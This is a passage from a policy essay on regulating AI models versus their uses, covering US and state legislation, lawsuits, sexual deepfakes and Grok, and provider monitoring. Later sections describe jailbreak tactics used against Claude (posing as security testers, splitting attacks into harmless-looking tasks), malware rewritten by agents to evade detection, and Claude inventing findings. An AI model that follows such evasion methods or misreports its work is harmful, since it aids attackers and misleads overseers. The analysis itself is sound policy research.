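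Howard thinks that would do too much harm. The few companies that held the full models would be far more powerful than their customers, and could use the models to build better ones. Others would steal the weights or spend about $100 million to train their own. He expects that only the rich and the unscrupulous would have the most powerful technology. He prefers to give everyone the full models, so that the many people with good intentions can defend against the few who lack them.

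Besides punishing misuse, Howard would make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, require safety checks on some of those connections, and secure dangerous equipment such as benchtop DNA printers. In late 2023 he co-founded Answer.AI, a company whose research draws on openly released models, so he too has a commercial interest in their availability.

IEEE Spectrum has since published an essay titled "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use." Dhar and Sedoc (2026), of New York University, argue in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that nobody can get hard guarantees from the technology, so governments and companies should limit its uses. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Howell (2026) takes the milder position that managing risk in the industries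 that apply AI matters as much as managing the most advanced, or "frontier", models, and that developers can't do it alone. This position is compatible with rules for developers.

### Hammers, protocols and word processors

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers even while someone is misusing it, whereas a hammer's maker is not present when someone uses the hammer. The provider's system writes every answer, and the provider can program it to refuse, keep a record of the request and close the account. The provider is therefore more like a locksmith whom a stranger asks to open a door, and we expect a locksmith to consider whose door it is.

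The slogan separates the model from its use, but every use of a hosted model is the model running on one company's machines. The hammer analogy fits open-weight models much better, because the developer can no longer see what anyone does with them after the download. Even then, the developer chose whether to release the model at all, a choice few hammer makers face.

The comparison with internet protocols has a similar weakness. A protocol is a published standard that nobody operates, while a chatbot is a service with an owner. Perault himself would regulate the application layer, meaning the browsers and websites that people use directly, and ChatGPT belongs to that layer. A legislator could therefore accept his rule and still require chatbots to refuse certain requests. Congress has also regulated how companies build networks, as in the 1994 wiretap rules.

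In April 2024 Howard compared models to web browsers, calculators and word processors (quoted in Willison 2024). He wrote that the creator of such a tool cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it, and that under liability only large companies with well-funded lawyers could make these tools. Howard is right that no developer can guarantee this, but few laws require a guarantee. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, requires credit bureaus only to make reasonable checks. A capable model also differs from a word processor because it might teach its user something about poisons.

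Howard's claim that training a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, has held up worst. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) cite experiments in the summer of 2026 in which developers' own unreleased models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and government websites. Howard could answer that a company testing a model is using it, but a rule on use would then apply inside the laboratory, where he and Perault did not want regulators.

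Rules on use can also cover more people than rules on models. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* discusses the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's thesis that regulating by use sounds friendlier to markets but often regulates far more. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets duties for AI in hiring, lending, schools and many other fields, so a small employer can fall under it without having trained a model. A law that covers only models costing 100 million dollars to train affects a handful of companies, which weakens Perault's point about start-ups. The point still partly holds, because start-ups that build on those models would bear some of the cost through higher prices or lost features.

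In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules on frontier AI models and rules on their uses may each miss the most worrying risks. They propose instead that a law cover large developers as companies, much as American law supervises banks and insurers. A regulator could then examine how a company tests its models and protects their weights, whatever its customers do.

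Perault's proposal depends most on whether police can find the misusers. His examples are fraud, civil rights violations and intimate images shared without consent, which usually leave a living victim who can complain. Even these offenders can be hard to catch, judging by the hundreds of identity theft reports for each federal conviction. He gives no example of a mass killing, where the law would act after people had died.

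### California's SB 1047

California came close to regulating development in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage, and to be able to shut a model down. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic criticised the first version but said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

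Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether a company deployed a model in a high-risk setting, an objection close to Howard's position. But he also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, which is a reason to regulate more models. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

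### The White House framework

President Trump's administration wanted one national policy to replace such state laws. According to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, Trump asked two of his advisers for proposals in a December 2025 executive order. The White House published the result on 20 March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a list of recommendations to Congress with no legal force.

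The framework would have Congress override, or "preempt", state laws that unduly burden AI. Fox News quotes the three sentences of the framework that are most relevant here.

- States should not regulate AI development, because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.
- States should not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it.
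- States should not penalise developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models."

Together the two sentences go further than Perault, who wants the law to regulate use, because the second would limit state rules on use as well. That would leave the states with little except general laws against wrongdoers, which is almost exactly what the argument for punishing misusers recommends.

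Under the White House's framework, states could still enforce generally applicable laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety against developers as well as users, according to *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a note by lawyers at Jenner & Block. States could also decide where companies build data centres and how state agencies use AI. The White House asks Congress to strengthen police tools against AI-enabled scams and opposes a new federal agency for AI.

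Cooper and colleagues compare the protection for developers with the 2005 immunity law for gun makers and with Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Both comparisons show how much Congress would have to add. Unlike the framework's sentence, the gun law has exceptions for a company's own wrongdoing. Section 230 protects companies that carry other people's words, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system.

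The word "penalise" is also unclear. A fine is plainly a penalty, but a state court's order that a developer compensate a victim might be one too. A Senate Commerce Committee document on an earlier preemption proposal warned that, because the Supreme Court treats private common-law suits as a form of regulation, a ban on state "regulation" could have ended wrongful-death suits.

The privacy group EPIC objected on the day of publication, and its director, Alan Butler, called the plan "light on protection" (*White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People*, 2026). Some Republicans were also unhappy. Cooper and colleagues report that more than 50 Republican state lawmakers had written to the White House on 3 March to defend state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn declined to endorse the framework and had her own draft, which the law firm Alston & Bird describes as notably different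 on developers' liability.

### What Congress has done since

The first bipartisan attempt in the House adopted the framework's distinction between development and use. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

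The sponsors had narrowed the bill's override of state law by the time they introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says states could no longer add their own duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. They would keep their general laws, their rules on users and on companies that deploy AI, and their laws protecting children. The summary mentions no immunity for developers whose customers commit crimes.

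The bill would regulate development directly. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would impose duties that increase with a company's size. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge their safety measures. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much like the targetedness formula's comparison of harm and value. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

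The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use to address an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. Renewal would require new findings, and the company could appeal to a court. The definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological or cyber weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", so the bill counts only the marginal risk from such help. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

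Senate negotiators have moved in the same direction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

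In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The framework asked Congress to shield developers and leave them largely alone, but the main bills since then would preempt some state laws in exchange for federal duties on developers.

### Two bills in Illinois

Illinois considered a more explicit shield in SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. Cutinello, reporting on a Senate hearing for The Daily Line, describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative. It covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, and included harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that a model helped someone make.

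Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for such harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also meet the publication condition by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

The developer would therefore owe no damages for ordinary negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a company could spend $20 million on tests that cut the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2% to 0.5%. The tests would reduce the expected harm by $30 million, so they are worth running. If the company were liable for negligence, it would expect to pay $40 million in damages by skipping them. Under SB 3444, it could publish its protocol, skip the tests and pay nothing unless a court found it reckless.

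Oddly, the threshold also meant that a careless developer would face ordinary lawsuits if its model contributed to serious injuries to 99 people, but would be protected if there were one more victim. Shavell's conditions weigh against protecting developers when harms are largest, because a misuser can never pay for those harms.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, collected reactions to the bill for Fortune. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called its approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent or recklessness is an unusual standard for highly dangerous activities. Munis also found no means in the bill of enforcing the safety plan. OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting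 people and businesses have the technology.

A limited shield has a better defence than the one OpenAI gave. After a disaster, a company looks negligent for any test it left out, and a single verdict could bankrupt it. American law already limits the liability of nuclear power plants for this reason, but it also requires their owners to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund for victims, and SB 3444 required neither.

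Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261. SB 3261 required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and set up a system for reporting catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It also made developers liable if their model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its position. It requires users of its chatbot to be adults, while OpenAI admits teenagers, so the rules on children would have cost OpenAI more.

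Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Wired that 90% of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. His description of the question leaves out the conditions in SB 3444, which might have changed some answers. The Illinois General Assembly lists the bill's last action as a return to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026.

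The legislature instead passed SB 315, which has no shield like the one in SB 3444 and includes the public disclosure and incident reporting that Anthropic had wanted in SB 3261. Capitol News Illinois reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, the House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. It doesn't give victims a right to sue, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*, so they must rely on the general law of negligence and defective products.

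### Suits over violent users

Families of people killed or injured by chatbot users are now testing that general law. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had noticed violent messages on the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Employees debated whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not report it, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. The attacker later opened another account.

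The family of a girl who was badly wounded at the school sued OpenAI in March, alleging that the company knew the attacker was planning violence and warned nobody. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company to explain itself. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

This allegation is much more specific than the one in Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson, which failed because it relied on general knowledge of crime. It concerns a single account whose messages OpenAI's staff had read. Courts have held some professionals responsible in comparable situations. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who learns that a patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

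A general duty to report would have drawbacks, however. If a chatbot had a billion users and its software flagged one in 100,000 of them each week for violent language, the company would have to report 10,000 people a week, most of them probably novelists, angry teenagers or people asking about the news. Police could not investigate them all, and users who feared a police visit might stop confiding in the chatbot. A duty that began only when an employee had read the messages and judged them dangerous would be far more precise, though it might tempt companies not to review messages.

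A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. He alleged that ChatGPT had advised the suspect on guns and ammunition, and on when and where on campus the suspect would find the most people. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged a crime.

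OpenAI's reply is that the information was available elsewhere, which is probably true of each answer taken singly. Many students want to know when a building is busy, but the question means something else after several about ammunition, and a provider can see the whole conversation. Prosecutors would have a harder task than the families in Canada, because a crime usually requires a guilty mind and perhaps no employee at the company knew about the conversation.

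In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that in long conversations before the killing, ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions that she was plotting against him. The estate argues that the product was defective and that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week before releasing the model he used. The suit does not depend on anyone at OpenAI having known about Soelberg.

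The 2005 law would defeat such a claim against a gun maker, because the killing was a deliberate crime. AI developers have no such statute. Under a broad reading of the third sentence of the White House framework, Congress would give them similar protection in state courts, which would probably defeat the Adams estate's claim and any American suit like the one over Tumbler Ridge.

### A suit to stop development

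On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit was brought under California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs argue that the companies know of the danger and continue anyway.

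Those warnings are useful evidence of what the companies knew, but the suit faces legal obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused any such loss. A judge might also leave the matter to Congress, which is debating a power to block models.

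An order to stop development would be the opposite of Perault's proposal and as blunt as the total ban in the targetedness example. It would leave today's models in use and prevent every use, good or bad, of the next ones. Misuse alone could justify that only if the harm were enormous, which is why the plaintiffs rely on warnings about the survival of humanity.

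## Sexual deepfakes: users, apps and general image models

"Nudify" apps, unlike general-purpose models, have hardly any legitimate uses. They turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person naked. The result is a sexual deepfake, an image or video that AI has made or altered to show a real person in a sexual way. About 90% of the victims are women and girls, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026).

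### How people make and spread the images

The Reddit users who began making fake nudes of celebrities in 2017 needed some skill to run the software. Kolina Koltai of Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, told Michigan Public that a convincing fake now costs a dollar or less.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies used to make sexual deepfakes. Many people use a purpose-built app or website. Others ask a general image model, such as the one behind xAI's chatbot Grok. People with more technical skill download an open-weight model and adapt it. Hobbyists have published almost 35,000 adaptations for making deepfakes, most of them sexual.

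Nudify apps and websites depend on large companies whose main business is something else. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph. People had downloaded them 705 million times, though presumably not always for that purpose. The apps had earned $117 million, and Google and Apple took a share. An audit of 85 nudify websites found that Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered content for 62 of them, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The sites also advertise on Instagram and take payment through card companies. Users share the images on X, on Telegram and on sites devoted to deepfakes.

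Any of these companies can cut off thousands of misusers at once, while a prosecutor has to find them one by one.

### The Take It Down Act

American lawmakers have mostly chosen to punish users. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes and found only five that explicitly applied to technology companies. The others mostly covered people who make, request or share the images.

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, combines the two approaches. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if a minor, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025) concludes that this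 part of the Act seems to target the users who post images rather than the platforms.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had a separate duty to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The FTC (2026), which enforces this duty, opened a website for complaints and wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that each offence can cost a platform up to $53,088 and that the agency also warned 12 websites to stop offering nudify tools. The removal duty suits those sites poorly, because a site that sends a picture only to the customer who ordered it may leave no public copy for the victim to complain about.

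Victims also have no clear way to sue under federal law. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), explains that the Act creates no express right to sue. A 2022 law lets victims sue over real images, but courts have not settled whether it covers forgeries.

### The first prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. He harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. He sent them real and AI-generated nude images, and sent one woman's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, so banning any one app would not have stopped him.

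Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that sentence must come from his other crimes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, because the Act allows only two or three years for each offence. Early detection did not stop him. He confessed to local police in January 2025, Beck reports, but by April he was sending the images to a colleague of one of his victims. Federal agents arrested him in June.

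Two more cases followed in May 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, Cornelius Shannon posted 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women, and Arturo Hernandez posted 113 albums showing about 50. Prosecutors say Shannon's albums received millions of views. Beck found no other defendants charged under the Act by mid-July 2026.

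Prosecutors have so far pursued people who stood out because they posted a great deal or kept harassing the same victims. Many others are harder to find. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) counted 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people on the anonymous message board 4chan. Ordinary people made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The difference may be partly because the earlier studies looked at other kinds of site, but it suggests that many users now choose victims they know.

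The same researchers found that a small group of producers kept the board supplied, and the most active one made 780 items. The small number of people involved should help the police, as it did against Boston's gangs, but the police in Boston knew the gang members by name. The producers on 4chan are anonymous, and they also teach newcomers how to make the images.

Other offenders are children. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles deepfake cases, told Michigan Public that the victims and perpetrators in most of his cases were between 14 and 16. Few people want to send a 14-year-old to prison, and a 14-year-old has no money to pay damages. Schools and juvenile courts can still respond, but by then the whole class may have seen the picture. A small obstacle would probably stop teenagers more often than other users, since many teenagers will use whatever app an advertisement offers.

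### Suing and banning the apps

San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, was one of the first officials to act against the suppliers. In August 2024 he sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. He argued that the operators broke California's law on unfair business practices by helping customers violate laws on intimate images and child abuse. By mid-2025 one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop, and ten of the sites had closed or blocked visitors from California.

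The operator of a nudify site advertises sexual deepfakes and makes each one itself, so it can hardly say, as Smith & Wesson could, that it merely knew some customers would misuse its product.

In July 2026 Chiu turned to the app stores, sending letters that demanded Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Both companies had already deleted dozens of nudify apps after press reports, so they had either missed these or let them in later.

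Britain has made it a crime to supply tools that generate sexual deepfakes. Its government promised in January 2026 to put a ban in a bill that has since become the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), issued on 15 October, gives police guidance on the new offences. The images are "purported" because they only appear to show the victim's body. Britain also punishes users. Since February 2026 it has been a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, even if nobody else sees it.

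In the EU, Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to add a similar prohibition to the AI Act. It covers systems built to generate child-abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such uses. The agreement gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

A ban on single-purpose deepfake apps easily satisfies the misuse formula because legitimate users lose almost nothing. How much harm it prevents depends on what other tools misusers can use.

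### Grok

In December 2025 Musk's social network, X, gave its users a new image generator from Grok. Users soon began replying to women's photographs with requests such as "put a bikini on her", and Grok posted the altered pictures in the same conversation, where anyone could see them. Some of the pictures showed children. Grok both made and published the pictures, whereas a nudify app's customer has to find somewhere to post them.

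Ding and colleagues cite Bloomberg's figure of more than 6,700 images an hour, which came from a researcher's count over one day in early January 2026. The five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour that day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million in nine days. At Bloomberg's hourly rate, the nine-day total would be about 1.4 million.

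These totals depend on what a reviewer counts as sexualised, and some of the people in the pictures may have consented. But even if only one image in ten was abusive, Grok was producing several times as many as the five leading sites combined.

Musk at first treated the trend as a joke and replied "perfect" to a picture of himself in a bikini. As criticism grew, he wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer consequences", according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn of the news site Techdirt. On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the Grok account. Free users could still make the same pictures on Grok's own website, in its app and elsewhere on X, because all of these services used the same model.

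A few days later X said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot and still got sexualised pictures for most of their requests, even when they told it the person had not agreed.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations of X. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed the suits on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to attract users and advertised a "spicy mode" that could produce nudity. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation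 of its consumer law.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, answered that making such material is a serious crime and that the people who do it should be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law." The company sued a Grok user in July, and Masnick and colleagues report that police have arrested several people for making child-abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Grok users are easier to trace than posters on 4chan because X can link each request to an account.

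But arrests of a few users did little about a service that was making thousands of images an hour, while the company could change the model's behaviour for everyone at once. If the model had refused to undress people in photographs, legitimate users would have lost very little. The refusals would perhaps have affected a swimwear shop that wanted to dress its models or an adult who wanted to alter a picture of themselves. The company would have a stronger defence if people had defeated careful safeguards, as some members of a Telegram group were trying to do.

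### Writing a rule that covers general models

The Grok episode shows why a ban limited to nudify apps can miss the largest source of images. Tennessee bans tools "designed for the purpose" of making such images, and Grok was not designed for that. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of any image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. But Ding and colleagues point out that the Arkansas law may not reach a nudify app until somebody has used it.

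Minnesota went further in May 2026. Its law forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service to "allow a user" to nudify an image with it. No image model refuses every bad request, so a company with good safeguards could arguably break this rule if even one user got round them. The EU and Arkansas avoid that problem by asking for reasonable safeguards, but judges or regulators then have to decide what is reasonable.

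xAI sued in July to block Minnesota's law as a violation of the First Amendment. Masnick, who thinks that people should shun both nudify apps and Grok's bikini pictures, nevertheless considers the law far too broad and the suit a good one.

### Takedowns, lawful pornography and foreign sites

Free-speech groups object that the Take It Down Act will also remove lawful images, and platforms do have an incentive to remove them. Suppose that keeping a picture online is worth $50 to a platform, but refusing a valid request may cost it $53,088. The platform saves money by deleting the picture whenever it thinks the chance that the request is valid is above about one in a thousand. The Act shields platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, and it sets no penalty for false requests. Supporters answer that only intimate images qualify, and that a victim cannot wait weeks while a fake spreads.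 Congress could keep the 48-hour limit and still add a right of appeal and a penalty for people who knowingly file false requests.

British performers describe a similar effect. According to IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026), platforms removed large amounts of consensual material in response to new pornography offences. Those offences are separate from the ban on nudify tools, which does not require platforms to delete anything. The episode is still a warning that companies facing a vague criminal law will remove more than it requires.

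Many operators of nudify and deepfake sites live abroad, and Koltai says they often buy several domain names so that they can reappear after a shutdown. But governments have closed some of the sites by working together. In June 2026, after a tip from Italy, American authorities seized the deepfake domains CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, and French police arrested a man in Nice who allegedly helped run them. In September, New York prosecutors seized 12 sites that carried fake sexual images of about 1,200 people (Cole 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said his office could act against any such site that people can open in Manhattan.

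Private companies can sometimes shut down a deepfake site without a court order. MrDeepFakes, the largest such site, had more than 650,000 users. It closed in May 2025 because a company that supplied an essential service cut it off.

Cutting off a supplier works less well against the models themselves. After Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models of real people in April 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face.

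## Hosted AI models: screening, bans and vetted access

Civitai could remove models of real people from its site, but not the copies users had already downloaded. A company that hosts its model keeps control of it after release, so it can both restrict the tool by refusing requests and help punish misusers by giving police records of their conversations.

### How monitoring could catch a misuser

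Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, describes how the two policies could work together against someone who wants help with a biological weapon. It assumes some users will find jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get past a model's safeguards, so the provider would not rely on the model to refuse.

1. It would remove risky biology from the main model's training data and offer that knowledge only through a separate service.
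2. Customers of the separate service would have to prove who they are, for example with a passport. This makes it harder to open a second account and easier for police to find the customer.
3. Several AI systems would check each request, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones.
4. The provider would permanently ban anyone it caught seeking a weapon and refer them to the FBI.

The checks don't need to be very good, because an amateur would need a lot of help. Suppose a would-be terrorist has to ask 100 questions and the checks have a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the chance of catching each question is independent of the others. Someone who finds a wording that the checks never notice will get all 100 questions through. Redwood proposes using several different checking systems and banning people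 early, so that nobody gets many chances to practise.

Screening reduces honest customers' privacy. If it wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000 for human review, a biologist who asks 100 questions has almost a 10% chance that a stranger will read at least one of them.

Redwood treats cybercrime differently. Thousands of people already hack for money, so AI does harm mainly by making their work cheaper, and a provider can tolerate missing more requests. Redwood guesses that letting through fewer than 100,000 criminal requests might keep the damage under 100 million dollars. But a provider can't move all of its AI's coding ability into a separate service, and it may not be able to ask every customer for a passport. Without that check, a banned person may be able to return with a new account.

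### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

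The group first had to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. The group's operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing clients' defences. They also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless by themselves, such as checking whether a password worked. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, sometimes at several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the first break-in and the theft of data. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

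Screening single requests failed here because a request from a spy can be identical to one from a security tester. Anthropic was able to notice the attack because all the small tasks passed through its own computers, but it did so only after the attack had gone on for some time. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had got into some of its targets.

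### What bans achieve

Providers ban many accounts. Anthropic studied 832 that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only cases with enough detail to analyse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, Russian spies used Claude to attack more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents rewrote the spies' malware until a security product no longer detected it.

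OpenAI's October 2026 bans concerned propaganda. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control through an invented person. Its local staff apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operatives used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. A separate Iranian group used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest article appeared in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans.

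A ban also does little to stop people from using other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned and used ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that misusers may use different models at different stages of their work.

Monitoring can be more useful than the ban that follows it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But the person also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and from these OpenAI learned about a much larger effort to suppress dissent. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*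 (2026) says Russian operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI used those reports to investigate what the campaigns had achieved, and found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

### Arrests and convictions

Very few of these cases are publicly known to have led to an arrest. Anthropic mentions none in its account of the Chinese campaign, and Antoniuk mentions none in the Russian and Iranian cases. Both companies publish their bans, but there seems to be no public count of arrests that began with a provider's tip. There may be more such arrests than are publicly known, because investigations can take years and police don't always reveal what started them.

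The misusers whom police have caught are mostly of a different kind, people within reach of the local police, such as James Strahler in Ohio and the arrested Grok users. In 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended sentence to another, a man who had used chatbots to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Many of the people in the providers' reports are beyond the reach of American police. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the propagandists there used VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Some operators work for a government that will not hand them over. Anthropic traced one hacking group to the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two members as undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking. It could ban their accounts but could not have them arrested. American prosecutors could charge such people, as they charged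 the soldiers accused of the Equifax theft, but would then have to wait for them to travel somewhere they could be arrested.

Other misusers hide behind somebody else's account. A customer's program sends an API key, a kind of password, with each request to a hosted model. Hackers search public code and phone apps for keys that companies have left there by mistake. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. The provider's records then point to an innocent customer. Monitoring therefore makes punishment more likely only when the provider knows who is behind the account.

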